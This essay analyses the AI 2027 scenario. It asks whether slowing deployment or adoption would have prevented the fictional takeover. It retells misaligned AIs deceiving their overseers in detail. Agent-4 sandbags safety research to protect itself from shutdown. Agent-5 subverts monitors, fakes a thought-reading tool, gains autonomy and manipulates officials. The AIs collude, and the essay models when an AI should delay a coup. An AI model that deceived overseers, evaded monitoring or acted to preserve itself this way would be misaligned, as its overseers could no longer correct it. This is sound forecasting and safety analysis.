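# Would slower deployment prevent an AI takeover? The race and slowdown endings of AI 2027

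## The scenario, the vote that splits it, and three meanings of deployment

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story. It follows a fictional American AI company, OpenBrain, from 2025 to the autumn of 2027, when the company's newest system outperforms every human at AI research and some of the staff suspect it is working against them. The story then splits into two endings, decided by a committee vote that goes 6 to 4 one way or the other. In one ending, the company keeps using the system, and by 2030 AIs control the world and have killed almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and switches to a safer way of building AIs, and humans stay in charge.

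In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over the future that humans can no longer take back. The story's easy moral, that going slower prevents this, is ambiguous because "slower" could apply to how fast the company builds better systems, how heavily it uses them itself, how soon it sells them, or how quickly everyone else adopts them. These four things happen at different speeds well before the vote.

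### Who wrote it, and how

Five people published the scenario online on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who had published a shorter scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, an announcement by the blogger Scott Alexander, says that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later, that he broke with the company in mid-2024, and that he founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. Alexander volunteered to rewrite the drafts so that people would want to read them. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Lifland said that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo.

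Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI 2027* that they started from the present, wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which people act out the choices of companies and governments, and more than 100 people commented on the text.

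The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point, which Lifland described to AXRP as conditioning on success. They changed whatever they thought a good outcome needed, so the two endings are not a controlled experiment. They still doubted that so short a slowdown would be enough. They recommend neither ending as a plan, but they think slowing down is the better vote.

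The level of detail can mislead as well. The authors tried to depict what they thought most likely on the large questions (timing, misalignment, the government's role), and made themselves choose an answer on the small ones. Lifland recalls that he and his co-authors gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs acquire in the story. They also didn't simply write down the most likely event for each month, because that would produce a future in which nothing strange ever happens. An upheaval with a 3% chance each month is unlikely in any given month, but has about an even chance of happening at least once over two years.

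### When the authors expect it

The title names the authors' modal year, the year they thought most likely at publication. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. The story has a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, but Lifland's median was 2030 for such an AI, which does the best engineer's coding work faster and more cheaply. He told AXRP that the plot roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. That median had moved later by publication, and delaying every event by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting. The authors also thought that progress during 2027, from an AI that mostly does a research engineer's job to one that beats humans at every task, could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than they depict.

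In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder, a similar but somewhat weaker milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the AI Futures Project estimated the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. The scenario also has China merging its AI companies into a single national effort, but as far as the group could tell, this had not happened.

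On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. Evidence from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, influenced them most. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. If METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is running five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

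That is a large shift to rest mainly on one report. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might hold progress back, as Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under half. Naam is more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AIs complete far shorter tasks in real research work than the scenario projected, and that the gap is growing. The report and Naam could both be right, since a company might speed up considerably by automating short tasks alone. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI capability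 would explode before 2029 and yield systems better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

Since August, the group has said explicitly that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. The dates help estimate when a company might face a decision like OpenBrain's, but not what slowing down would achieve.

### The story up to the vote

OpenBrain begins three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. Its strategy is to build AIs that are good at AI research and use them to help build the next ones. AI 2027 tracks the effect with a research multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of work with AI yields as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier includes the time that experiments take, but it covers only better algorithms, which AI 2027 credits with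 about half of AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

| System, and when it first appears at this level | Research multiplier | Who can use it before the vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-1, early 2026 | 1.5 | OpenBrain, then the public |
| Agent-2, January 2027 | 3 | OpenBrain; China after a theft in February |
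| Agent-3, March 2027 | 4, rising to 10 by June and 25 by August | OpenBrain; from August, close allies in a limited way |
| Agent-3-mini, July 2027 | none given | The public |
| Agent-4, September 2027 | 50 | OpenBrain |

In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, but research goes only four times faster. Experiments still need computing time, and the AIs have not yet learned to choose which experiments to run. By September they have learned this skill, and roughly 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human, think about fifty times faster than a person and make a year's algorithmic progress every week.

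China's leading company, which AI 2027 calls DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026 and short of computing power. In February 2027 Chinese intelligence steals the weights of Agent-2, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. DeepCent can now use Agent-2 for its own research. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage. By August DeepCent is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 to OpenBrain's 25 and about half as much computing power. OpenBrain's two-month lead over its nearest rival affects the arguments the committee later hears.

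Agent-3 also reasons differently from its predecessors, which work through hard problems in a chain of thought, ordinary language that the model writes out before it answers or acts. This is slow because everything the model carries forward has to pass through tokens, the words and word fragments of its output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, about as much as a single number inside the model. Agent-3 instead feeds vectors of several thousand numbers back into itself and keeps its long-term memory in the same form. AI 2027 calls this neuralese and estimates that it could transmit over 1,000 times more information. Humans cannot read it, so to find out what Agent-3 is thinking, researchers have to ask it for a summary or examine the vectors with weak tools.

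The scenario depends heavily on this technical guess. *AI 2027* acknowledges that if the AIs that first automate AI research still have a mostly faithful chain of thought, one that shows the reasoning they actually use, misalignment becomes much easier to notice and the story becomes more optimistic. As far as the authors knew when they published, no leading company had put neuralese into its frontier models.

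An AI is misaligned when it has goals other than those its developers meant to instil, and adversarially misaligned when it also works against them. OpenBrain writes its intended goals and rules into a document called the Spec and trains its models to follow it, but cannot check whether they have internalized it. AI 2027 describes Agent-2 as mostly aligned. Agent-3 is misaligned, but not adversarially so. It is honest where training can verify its answers, and elsewhere it produces whatever looks good to the company. Agent-4 is trained mostly to succeed at long and difficult tasks. A small part of its training aims at honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, that part rewards claims that merely look honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. It knows that OpenBrain wants something else. It does not try to escape,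 because it expects to design its successor, Agent-5, and plans to make that system loyal to Agent-4.

### The evidence against Agent-4

Agent-4 comes under suspicion when Agent-3, which tests it, adds random noise to copies of it and they get better at some alignment research. Noise should make a system worse, and it brings no such improvement on most other tasks. The natural explanation is that Agent-4 has been putting effort into doing that research badly, and the noise disrupts this effort. Probes, which are tools trained to recognise patterns of bad intent inside a model, also keep flagging thoughts of deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Attempts to provoke misbehaviour turn up some warning signs too.

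Each finding has a possible innocent explanation. Both the probes and the provocations produce false alarms. The safety team has also trained deliberately misaligned models and found that OpenBrain's methods would neither fix such a model nor reliably detect it. This makes every clean test result less reassuring, but it doesn't prove anything about Agent-4 in particular. Staged temptations don't settle the question either, because they are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work and Agent-4 can tell when it is in one. The noise result seems to be the strongest evidence, because it is hard to see what else would produce that pattern, but it is still an inference from test scores.

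The safety researchers circulate a memo urging the company to suspend Agent-4, bring back Agent-3, and have it design a less capable but transparent system. The leadership is interested but hesitates because of DeepCent. In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, and the public learns that Agent-4 exists. Congress sends subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House, which also fears the power OpenBrain has gathered, expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of government representatives and company leaders.

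The worried researchers ask this committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project now depends on an AI that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of takeover. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive while the Chinese threat is plain. They say a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged DeepCent, probably by military strikes, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute, and they consider both unlikely. Some add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm under Agent-3's monitoring inside a secure datacentre. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because Agent-4 is much more capable than its monitor and already runs the company's cybersecurity. The chief executive feigns neutrality and proposes a compromise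 that would give Agent-4 extra safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

The two camps' underlying disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof. The safety team cannot prove that Agent-4 is hostile, and nobody can show that it is safe. Whether slowing down is worth giving up two months of lead depends on whether the committee requires proof of danger before it slows down or proof of safety before it continues.

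### Four paces

The committee votes on whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4 inside the company. This is a vote about internal deployment, which means a company using an AI system it built, mainly for AI research, before any outsider has access. In June 2027, for example, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 that write, test and ship code on their own.

The pace of development is how fast more capable systems are built. The most extreme example is the multiplier's rise from 3 in January 2027 to 50 in September. In the story, this pace is closely tied to internal deployment because the AIs in use do most of the research that produces their successors. Even so, a company could cut one by more than the other. If OpenBrain stopped using Agent-4 and went back to Agent-3 at its August level, research would still run about 25 times faster than with humans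 alone, by AI 2027's numbers.

External release means making a system available to customers, government or the public. OpenBrain does this in July 2027 with Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper. By then, rivals have come close to what OpenBrain had in January, and they are lobbying for rules to slow OpenBrain down. Release brings some scrutiny. Outside evaluators get the model a week beforehand, and one finds that, after further training on public data, it is alarmingly good at helping amateurs design a biological weapon.

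Diffusion is the spread of a released technology through firms, public bodies, armies and daily life, and its speed is separate from the speed of release. In late 2026, the US Defense Department wants OpenBrain's systems and can get them, but its procurement rules slow their integration. Agent-3-mini spreads much faster. Soon after its release, companies have almost stopped hiring new programmers, and a tenth of Americans consider an AI a close friend.

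People use "deployment" to mean internal use, release or spread. In the story, OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but the agreement counts only external deployment, so the British know nothing about the systems that matter most.

By the time of the vote, OpenBrain has been withholding its strongest systems from the public for most of a year. It holds back Agent-2 because it considers it too dangerous and would rather focus on internal research. It never puts Agent-3 on the market, though in August America's closest intelligence allies get limited access to some copies. Agent-4 stays entirely inside the company. Of these newer models, the public can use only Agent-3-mini. Kokotajlo and colleagues note the irony that safety researchers had long worried that internal use would speed up AI research beyond what humans could follow,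 while OpenBrain treats the same danger as a reason to tell the public less.

Cautious release therefore does not prevent Agent-4 from being built or China from getting Agent-2. It may even make matters worse, because outsiders learn late how far the technology has advanced. But Agent-4 is still a program in one company's datacentres, with no customers or armies, and to take over the world it would have to act outside them. Which of these paces, if slowed, would change the ending?

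## How the race ending reaches takeover, and which steps need wide deployment

The race ending begins in October 2027, when the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, and it reaches its climax in mid-2030. About eight months after the vote, the public gets access to the AI that later takes over. AI 2027 places people's last plausible chance of staying in control before that release. Slower release could therefore have prevented the takeover only if the steps that led people to lose that chance, or the steps that made the loss permanent, depended on wide release.

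### Two months inside OpenBrain

After the vote, OpenBrain announces new safety measures, but these amount to editing the Spec and retraining Agent-4 a little with a new technique. The warning signs then stop. In *AI 2027*, they stop because Agent-4 has become more careful, and the fixes have failed.

Agent-4's main task is now the research needed to build Agent-5. It has to work out how to make a more capable AI keep its maker's goals, a problem OpenBrain could not solve, but it has far more labour available. Some 300,000 copies work at 60 times human speed, which in raw working hours equals 18 million people. Kokotajlo and Lifland, in their notes to the scenario, estimate that OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers with access to the project, plus many copies of Agent-3. Those copies can program experiments quickly, but people have to judge the results because Agent-3 can't reliably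 tell a good solution from one that only looks good.

Agent-4 does most of its plotting in plain view, because research into making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 looks much like research into making it follow the Spec. Weaker AIs flag some of Agent-4's lies as suspicious. When the researchers ask about them, Agent-4 claims the work is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing explanations. The company ignores the memos that follow.

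In November, Agent-4 comes to understand its own network well enough to rewrite much of it as readable, though very long, computer code, and the result is Agent-5. Agent-4's own goals are a complicated mix of drives, and it has not worked out which of them it would endorse on reflection. It puts that question off and gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering power and removing threats. After some debate about control, OpenBrain puts 400,000 copies of Agent-5 to work internally.

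The company still has older models watching the new one. But Agent-5 is cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and OpenBrain finds it hard to justify paying more for a weaker AI, so Agent-2, which is far less capable, does most of the monitoring. Agent-5 also designed much of the monitoring system. It lets the humans read all the real code, which they cannot understand, because they might notice faked code. Agent-5 also prepares evidence for the committee, including a tool for reading a model's thoughts from its internal activity. The tool gives accurate results in every test case and then falsely shows the model's thoughts to be harmless.

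Agent-5 also shows the committee that, with more freedom, it could run power plants better, invent profitable products, and carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China. The committee grants it more autonomy. China, now three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause, partly because its own safety researchers have frightened the General Secretary. OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning, and the President agrees.

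Up to this point, the AIs have needed computing power, the company's trust and a committee willing to believe good news, all of which internal deployment provides. If OpenBrain had sold nothing to the public in 2027, events would have gone the same way, and possibly faster. Scott Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, expects companies to release few new models during such a period because they would rather spend resources on speeding up their research.

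### From the cabinet to the factories

In December 2027, powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5, which talks to them through a charming video avatar. Almost all of them use it for hours a day. Agent-5 subtly slants its advice and trades favours among them. Some copies run on isolated government computers to protect secrets, but Agent-5 has built in loopholes that let these copies pass the secrets on. Many more people can use software and small AIs that Agent-5 has designed, but not Agent-5 itself.

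By mid-2028, the copies of Agent-5 have lived through a century in six months, running at an average of 200 times human speed. Agent-5 controls all of OpenBrain's computing power and has completely subverted the monitoring. OpenBrain now releases it to the public, after a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use) shows that it would always refuse malicious requests. Kokotajlo and Lifland remark that this safety case is true. However, it doesn't cover what Agent-5 might do by itself.

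Next, Agent-5 convinces American military commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, while China's AI, DeepCent-2, makes the same argument in Beijing. The two AIs have different goals but have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans. The American commanders put aside their discomfort about removing people from military decisions. To build weapons faster, both countries create special economic zones, where an AI plans production and the usual regulations do not apply. Human workers build the first factories, with Agent-5 directing every detail through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month.

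In 2029 the two countries end their arms race with a treaty proposed by their AIs. Each side agrees to replace its AI with Consensus-1, a jointly designed successor that is supposed to help both nations flourish but actually serves a compromise between the two misaligned AIs. International monitors watch America install the new model on all the chips that ran the old one. By early 2030 Consensus-1's factories have filled the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months it expands around the remaining human areas. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, which spread quietly until it triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

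| Date | Step | Least deployment that the step needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2027 | OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 and applies quick fixes | Internal |
| October–November 2027 | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve it | Internal |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 takes over the research and wins more autonomy | Internal |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 becomes adviser to senior officials | Access for a few officials |
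| By mid-2028 | The public can use Agent-5, and the economy changes | External release, then diffusion |
| 2028 | Armed forces adopt Agent-5; the zones reach a million robots a month | Diffusion through armies and industry |
| 2029 | Consensus-1 replaces both countries' AIs | Officials' trust on both sides, plus the diffusion that has already put AIs in charge of weapons and factories |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills humanity | Diffusion: laboratories, factories and drones under its control |

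Public release matters less to the takeover than its prominence suggests. It brings money and goodwill, which help Agent-5, but an army can adopt an AI under a government contract, and a factory zone needs only permits and investors. If OpenBrain had kept Agent-5 away from consumers but still supplied the Pentagon, most of the steps toward takeover could still have happened. A policy of slower deployment would have to cover military and industrial uses as well as consumer products.

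### When people could still have switched it off

The scenario describes December 2027, before the factory zones exist, as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. In a review of one of his older essays, Kokotajlo stood by a similar but more general claim. He held that the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent a disaster, will probably come before world economic growth speeds up. The scenario illustrates this slightly awkwardly, since GDP is already growing rapidly that month.

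In the account of that month, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but it holds back because the humans could still likely "pull the plug" if they tried. They have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical power, and they supply the electricity that Agent-5 runs on. They still have these advantages on 1 January 2028, but if the scenario is right about the date, there is no longer any realistic prospect that the people in charge would want to use them. Those people decided in late 2027 that OpenBrain's AIs were aligned, and everything since has seemed to confirm it, as Kokotajlo (2025) wrote in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion of a critique by the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin.

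The December date is a judgement about politics, and it seems less firm than a named month suggests. A leak in February 2028 as damaging as the one in October 2027 might still frighten a president into cutting the power. That would be harder by then but still possible, although officials would depend on Agent-5 for advice and DeepCent-2 would be nearly capable enough to collude with it. By late 2029 an order to cut the power would fail even if every human wanted to give it, because AIs would control the weapons and much of the industry.

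Until Agent-5 is widely deployed, people could still stop it, though they are unlikely to. Wide deployment removes that chance, and only then is it a takeover in the full sense, although the scenario's authors would reply that a chance nobody will ever use matters little.

Wide deployment also lets the AIs do without people. Alexander points out that a misaligned AI needs its own industrial base before it can kill everyone without losing power. In December 2027, humans run the power stations, repair the cooling systems and make the chips, so an Agent-5 that killed them then would soon stop running. Adoption builds trust too. By 2029 most diseases have cures, displaced workers have a luxurious income, and each week without treachery makes people more confident that alignment worked.

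The possible speed of the physical build-up is much less certain than the politics. AI 2027 models it on the American economy's conversion to war production in the Second World War. Alexander's example is Ford's Willow Run factory, which was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government asked for it. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's story, a million superintelligences direct the conversion, and it goes about five times faster than in the war. Alexander says he is sceptical of this part.

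AI 2027 bases the growth that follows on a rough comparison. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, and AI 2027 guesses that the plant itself weighs well under a million tons. If a factory can make its own weight in goods in less than a year, a fully robotic economy might copy itself about that fast. But making a factory's weight in cars is very different from making a second factory, with its machine tools and chips. Even the growth rate AI 2027 gives looks too slow for its ending, in which the robot economy fills large parts of the ocean. It describes growth speeding up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which would shorten the economy's doubling time from 20 years to between seven and eight months. At that rate, production would rise from a million robots a month at the end of 2028 to roughly three million a month a year later.

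It may well be, then, that the factories would take ten years where the story allows two. Would that save anyone?

### If only release and adoption were slower

Suppose everything happens as in the race ending until November 2027. OpenBrain wins its vote, Agent-4 builds Agent-5, and Agent-5 does the company's research. But governments then keep Agent-5 away from the public, the armed forces and industry for ten years, out of caution or because bureaucracies are slow.

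Kokotajlo and Lifland say that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, so it can wait to attempt a coup. It wants resources on a cosmic scale, and it would lose only a tiny fraction of what it could eventually reach by starting to settle space a few years later, whereas it might lose everything if a coup failed.

The price of waiting is the risk that people discover the truth while they can still act on it. Let *p* be the chance that a coup succeeds now, *q* the chance that it succeeds once the AI has factories and armies, and *r* the chance in each year that people find the AI out and switch it off. Ignoring the sliver, waiting *T* years is the better plan for the AI when

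*q*(1 − *r*)^*T* > *p*.

The scenario contains no such figures, but made-up ones show how much the AI's choice depends on *r*, its yearly risk of exposure. If *p* is 60% and *q* is 95%, an AI that faces a 1% risk each year should be willing to wait about 45 years. At 5% it should wait almost nine years, and at 20% only about two. Slowing adoption raises *T* but does not by itself change *r*, and if *r* is small, the AI outlasts any delay a government is likely to keep up.

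This argument assumes a patient AI. An AI that cared mainly about the next few months would have less reason to wait, though perhaps also less reason to plan a takeover. Agent-5 and its successor show only modest patience. They wait about two and a half years after a coup first looks possible, and they grow stronger during that time. Waiting for decades in a datacentre without gaining new powers would take more patience, and the scenario gives no evidence about how an AI would behave in that situation.

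Agent-5 would also keep working during the delay. Each copy thinks at 200 times human speed, so ten years would give it 2,000 years of thinking. The policy slows only release and adoption, so OpenBrain would go on developing new systems, and Agent-5 already knows how to make a successor loyal to itself. If the policy still allowed senior officials to consult Agent-5, the people enforcing the delay would be taking its advice.

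Economic rivalry would push them the same way. Alexander compares a country that grows at 25% a year with half-hearted automation to one that grows at 50% with full automation, and calls a delay of more than a year or so slow-motion national suicide. At those rates, if the two economies started at the same size, the faster one would be about two and a half times as large after five years. The rates are speculative, but even a much smaller gap would put pressure on the slower country. A delay under this pressure would probably postpone the takeover until the governments give in.

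### What would turn a delay into prevention

Delay would prevent takeover if people used the time to discover that Agent-5 is misaligned. In the discussion of Buterin's critique, Lifland said the AIs must keep humans from learning how to evaluate alignment, including the method the AIs themselves use. He thought a superintelligence could probably do this, but that having to do it for a long time might seriously constrain an AI only somewhat smarter than people. The slowdown ending depends on such a discovery, with investigators exposing Agent-4 within weeks of the vote.

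Tom Davidson, another participant, suggested how people might catch an AI that was holding back. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive technologies and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train against it. Kokotajlo doubted this would work. He expected the AIs to fund plenty of impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop them, and he thought people would never agree on what the gaps meant. He compared this with OpenAI, which does not pursue every reform that would limit its own power. Some people find that suspicious, but they can't build a consensus that the company is acting in bad faith.

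Lukas Finnveden replied that OpenBrain has far more leverage over its AI than a few critics have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that things would be different if the whole company distrusted Agent-5 and wanted such defences, but said he was imagining leaders who trusted it. The two positions are compatible, because Davidson's test could work even if nobody with the authority to run it in the race ending would see the need. In the inequality, *r* depends on how suspicious the humans are and what tools they have, so extra years help only if someone uses them to increase that suspicion or improve those tools.

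Competition could also raise the risk of exposure. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later variant of the story, two American companies are only one month behind OpenBrain. If Agent-5 had rivals that close, it could not count on staying ahead through a long delay, and a rival company's AI might expose it. Davidson argued that a single AI willing to side with humans could inform on all the others. Finnveden thought humans were unlikely to credibly offer an AI enough to make this worthwhile, and expected misaligned AIs to share the gains among themselves, as Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 do.

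Slow adoption is valuable here because it keeps humans, rather than Agent-5, in charge of the power stations and the army. If someone proves in 2031 that Agent-5 is secretly working against humans, they can act on the proof only if they still have that control. They also need to investigate Agent-5, because otherwise they wouldn't know they had to act.

The other way to prevent takeover is to permanently deny AIs the physical means to carry it out. An AI like Agent-5 that never ran weapons, factories or laboratories could not replace the people it depends on, and in principle they could still shut it down even if they never learned its goals. But the ban would have to hold in every country with such an AI, for as long as the AI existed, even though the AI would be a persuasive adviser with a strong interest in ending the ban. It would also have to cover more than robots, because Agent-5 could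 hire people. In the story, human workers built the first factories by following instructions on their phones.

A ban that looked permanent would also change Agent-5's calculation. In the story, it doesn't escape from its datacentre because it expects the humans to hand over power anyway, and an escape might attract attention. One reason Kokotajlo and Lifland give for why a misaligned AI might try to escape after all is that copies on the outside could act aggressively without human approval. That reason grows stronger if approval is never coming. The open coup that Agent-5 rejects in December 2027 would also become more attractive, because a risky attempt may be its best remaining option if it can't win safely by waiting.

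Humans would have better odds against an AI that gambled on a takeover in 2028 than against Consensus-1 in 2030. Kokotajlo admits that a real conflict would probably be less clean than the one in the scenario, and he can imagine a messy war instead of a single decisive strike. He still thinks humanity's position would be grim once its first superintelligence is deceptive and both its makers and the government trust it, because the AI would be more skilled and start from a stronger position. Slower adoption would weaken the AI's starting position.

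## What the slowdown ending changes, and what it does not slow

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down and reassess because of public anger after the leak and the members' own fear of misalignment. OpenBrain first locks Agent-4's shared memory, which the copies had been using to pass each other thoughts that no human could read. This step has little to do with speed. Agent-4 keeps running, but its roughly half a million copies now have to message each other in English on Slack.

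### How OpenBrain catches Agent-4

The copies can no longer coordinate easily, and they are stuck with the lies Agent-4 told before the lock. Many invent new lies to protect the old ones. The alignment team uses weaker models, fast enough to read every message, to search for these lies, and then trains a lie detector on them. Lie detectors for AIs already existed, but Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in their notes that the companies ignored them because of frequent false alarms.

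OpenBrain also vets several dozen outside alignment researchers and brings them into the project. It previously had only about ten people with at least a year's experience in alignment, so its expertise grows fivefold. The newcomers are less likely to share the company's assumptions.

The enlarged team goes back over Agent-4's work on interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour. It takes frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolates them, and asks each one the same questions. Every version claims that the research is too complicated for humans and gives an indecipherable explanation. The versions can settle on this story without communicating because it is the simplest one. But when the questioners, who are interpretability experts, press for details, the versions contradict each other. With help from the new lie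 detector, the team works out that Agent-4 has mostly solved interpretability and that its discoveries are not completely beyond human understanding. Agent-4 hid them so it could use them to make the next AI loyal to itself.

OpenBrain's leaders now shut Agent-4 down and restart older models such as Agent-3. When the committee voted, it had no proof that Agent-4 was hostile, but the vote gave the safety team the staff and authority to look for proof. In the race ending, Agent-4 makes the same excuse about complicated research, and nobody isolates its copies to check.

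This investigation doesn't strictly require slower research. Agent-4 keeps working on its assigned tasks while the team investigates it, and OpenBrain could have questioned frozen copies without voting to slow down. But in the race ending, Agent-4 finishes Agent-5 in November, so a team investigating while the project ran at full speed would have had only weeks to make its case.

### A weaker model that people can read

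The alignment team explores dozens of research agendas and puts the most resources into faithful chain of thought. This work leads to a new model, Safer-1, which OpenBrain builds on Agent-2's pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenBrain removes the neuralese so that Safer-1 has to reason in English. It also avoids training the written thoughts to look nice, because a model trained that way could learn to describe a bad plan in harmless words. Other software paraphrases the reasoning, which makes it harder to hide a coded message in the choice of words. For large tasks, separate copies make the plan, explain it and carry it out.

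Safer-1 is still misaligned because its training environment, largely the same as Agent-4's, still rewards deception and power-seeking. But people can generally follow its thinking and would quickly notice any substantial plot, so they are safe from it even though its goals are wrong.

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes, OpenBrain gets Agent-4 to help train Safer-1 because AI research has become too fast for unassisted humans to keep up, and the company thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control. In the main story, Agent-4 is shut down before Safer-1 appears, so it presumably helps either just before the shutdown or through closely guarded copies. Either way, an AI that planned to corrupt its successor helps build the model that replaces it, and in the story this turns out well.

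OpenBrain's longer plan, which an appendix to *AI 2027* sets out, has five steps:

1. Train Safer-1 and use it as a researcher that is misaligned but controlled, because people can read its reasoning.
2. Try out different training environments on Safer-1, and read its reasoning to see which goals and principles from the Spec have taken hold.
3. Train Safer-2, which has the same readable design but a better training environment, so that it acquires the right goals.
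4. Build Safer-3 on a more advanced design, similar to Agent-4's. People can no longer follow its reasoning, but Safer-2 can.
5. Keep repeating the fourth step, so that each AI oversees a more capable successor.

By reading a model's reasoning, OpenBrain can finally check whether the model has internalized the Spec. The researchers compare the reasoning with the Spec, adjust the training, and compare again. They go through many misaligned models this way before they get to Safer-2.

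The appendix also lists methods the better training might include. OpenBrain could limit what a model knows about its own situation during parts of training, making it harder for the model to fake good behaviour. It could have AIs debate each other to reward true answers more reliably. It could also spend 40% of its training compute on alignment instead of 1%, which would be expensive for a company in a race and is unrelated to when anyone releases a product.

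Safer-2 is ready in January 2028. It is aligned, its reasoning is readable, and it performs about as well as the October version of Agent-4. Hundreds of alignment researchers joined the project in the month before, but AIs did most of the intellectual work and all of the coding. AI 2027 estimates that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work without AIs. OpenBrain's pause is short only because its AIs already do research very fast. A company that paused earlier, with weaker AIs, would have more time but less help from them.

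The fourth step gives up the readable reasoning that made the first three possible. Safer-3 arrives in February, so humans can read the reasoning of OpenBrain's best model for only about three months. After that, they depend on Safer-2 being both honest and able to judge a smarter AI. People check the first model themselves, and each AI is then supposed to ensure that the next one is aligned. If each handover had a 95% chance of preserving alignment (an invented figure), the chance that alignment survived would be about 90% after two handovers and 60% after ten.

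OpenBrain's staff know they are taking this risk. When Safer-4 becomes superintelligent in April, they disagree about whether it is aligned. The tests and the safety case look good, but AIs wrote most of them. Some people beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. The committee in the race ending was also given a convincing case by the AI it was judging. The officials in the slowdown ending can't check Safer-4 much better than that committee could check Agent-5, but they have the advantage that the earlier work on Safer-2 succeeded.

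### What the pause costs

Agent-4 has reached a research multiplier of 70 by the time OpenBrain shuts it down, while Safer-1 has barely reached 20. A multiplier of 70 means that one month produces as much algorithmic progress as 70 months of research without AI. In each month at the lower speed, OpenBrain therefore forgoes progress that would take 50 months without AI, a little over four years.

The loss in capability is smaller than the multipliers suggest, because very fast research soon runs into diminishing returns. Overall progress, which also depends on computing power, speeds up only about 35 times at a multiplier of 70 and about 10 times at a multiplier of 20. Safer-1 is slower than Agent-4, but it still works faster than any model OpenBrain had in the first half of 2027. The company's multiplier was 10 in June and 25 in August.

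A two-month lead over DeepCent means that DeepCent is now where OpenBrain was two months ago. The published multipliers fit this, since DeepCent reaches 10 in August, two months after OpenBrain. At the end of October, Safer-1's multiplier of 20 puts OpenBrain back roughly where it was in late July. OpenBrain doesn't return to its October level until Safer-2 in January.

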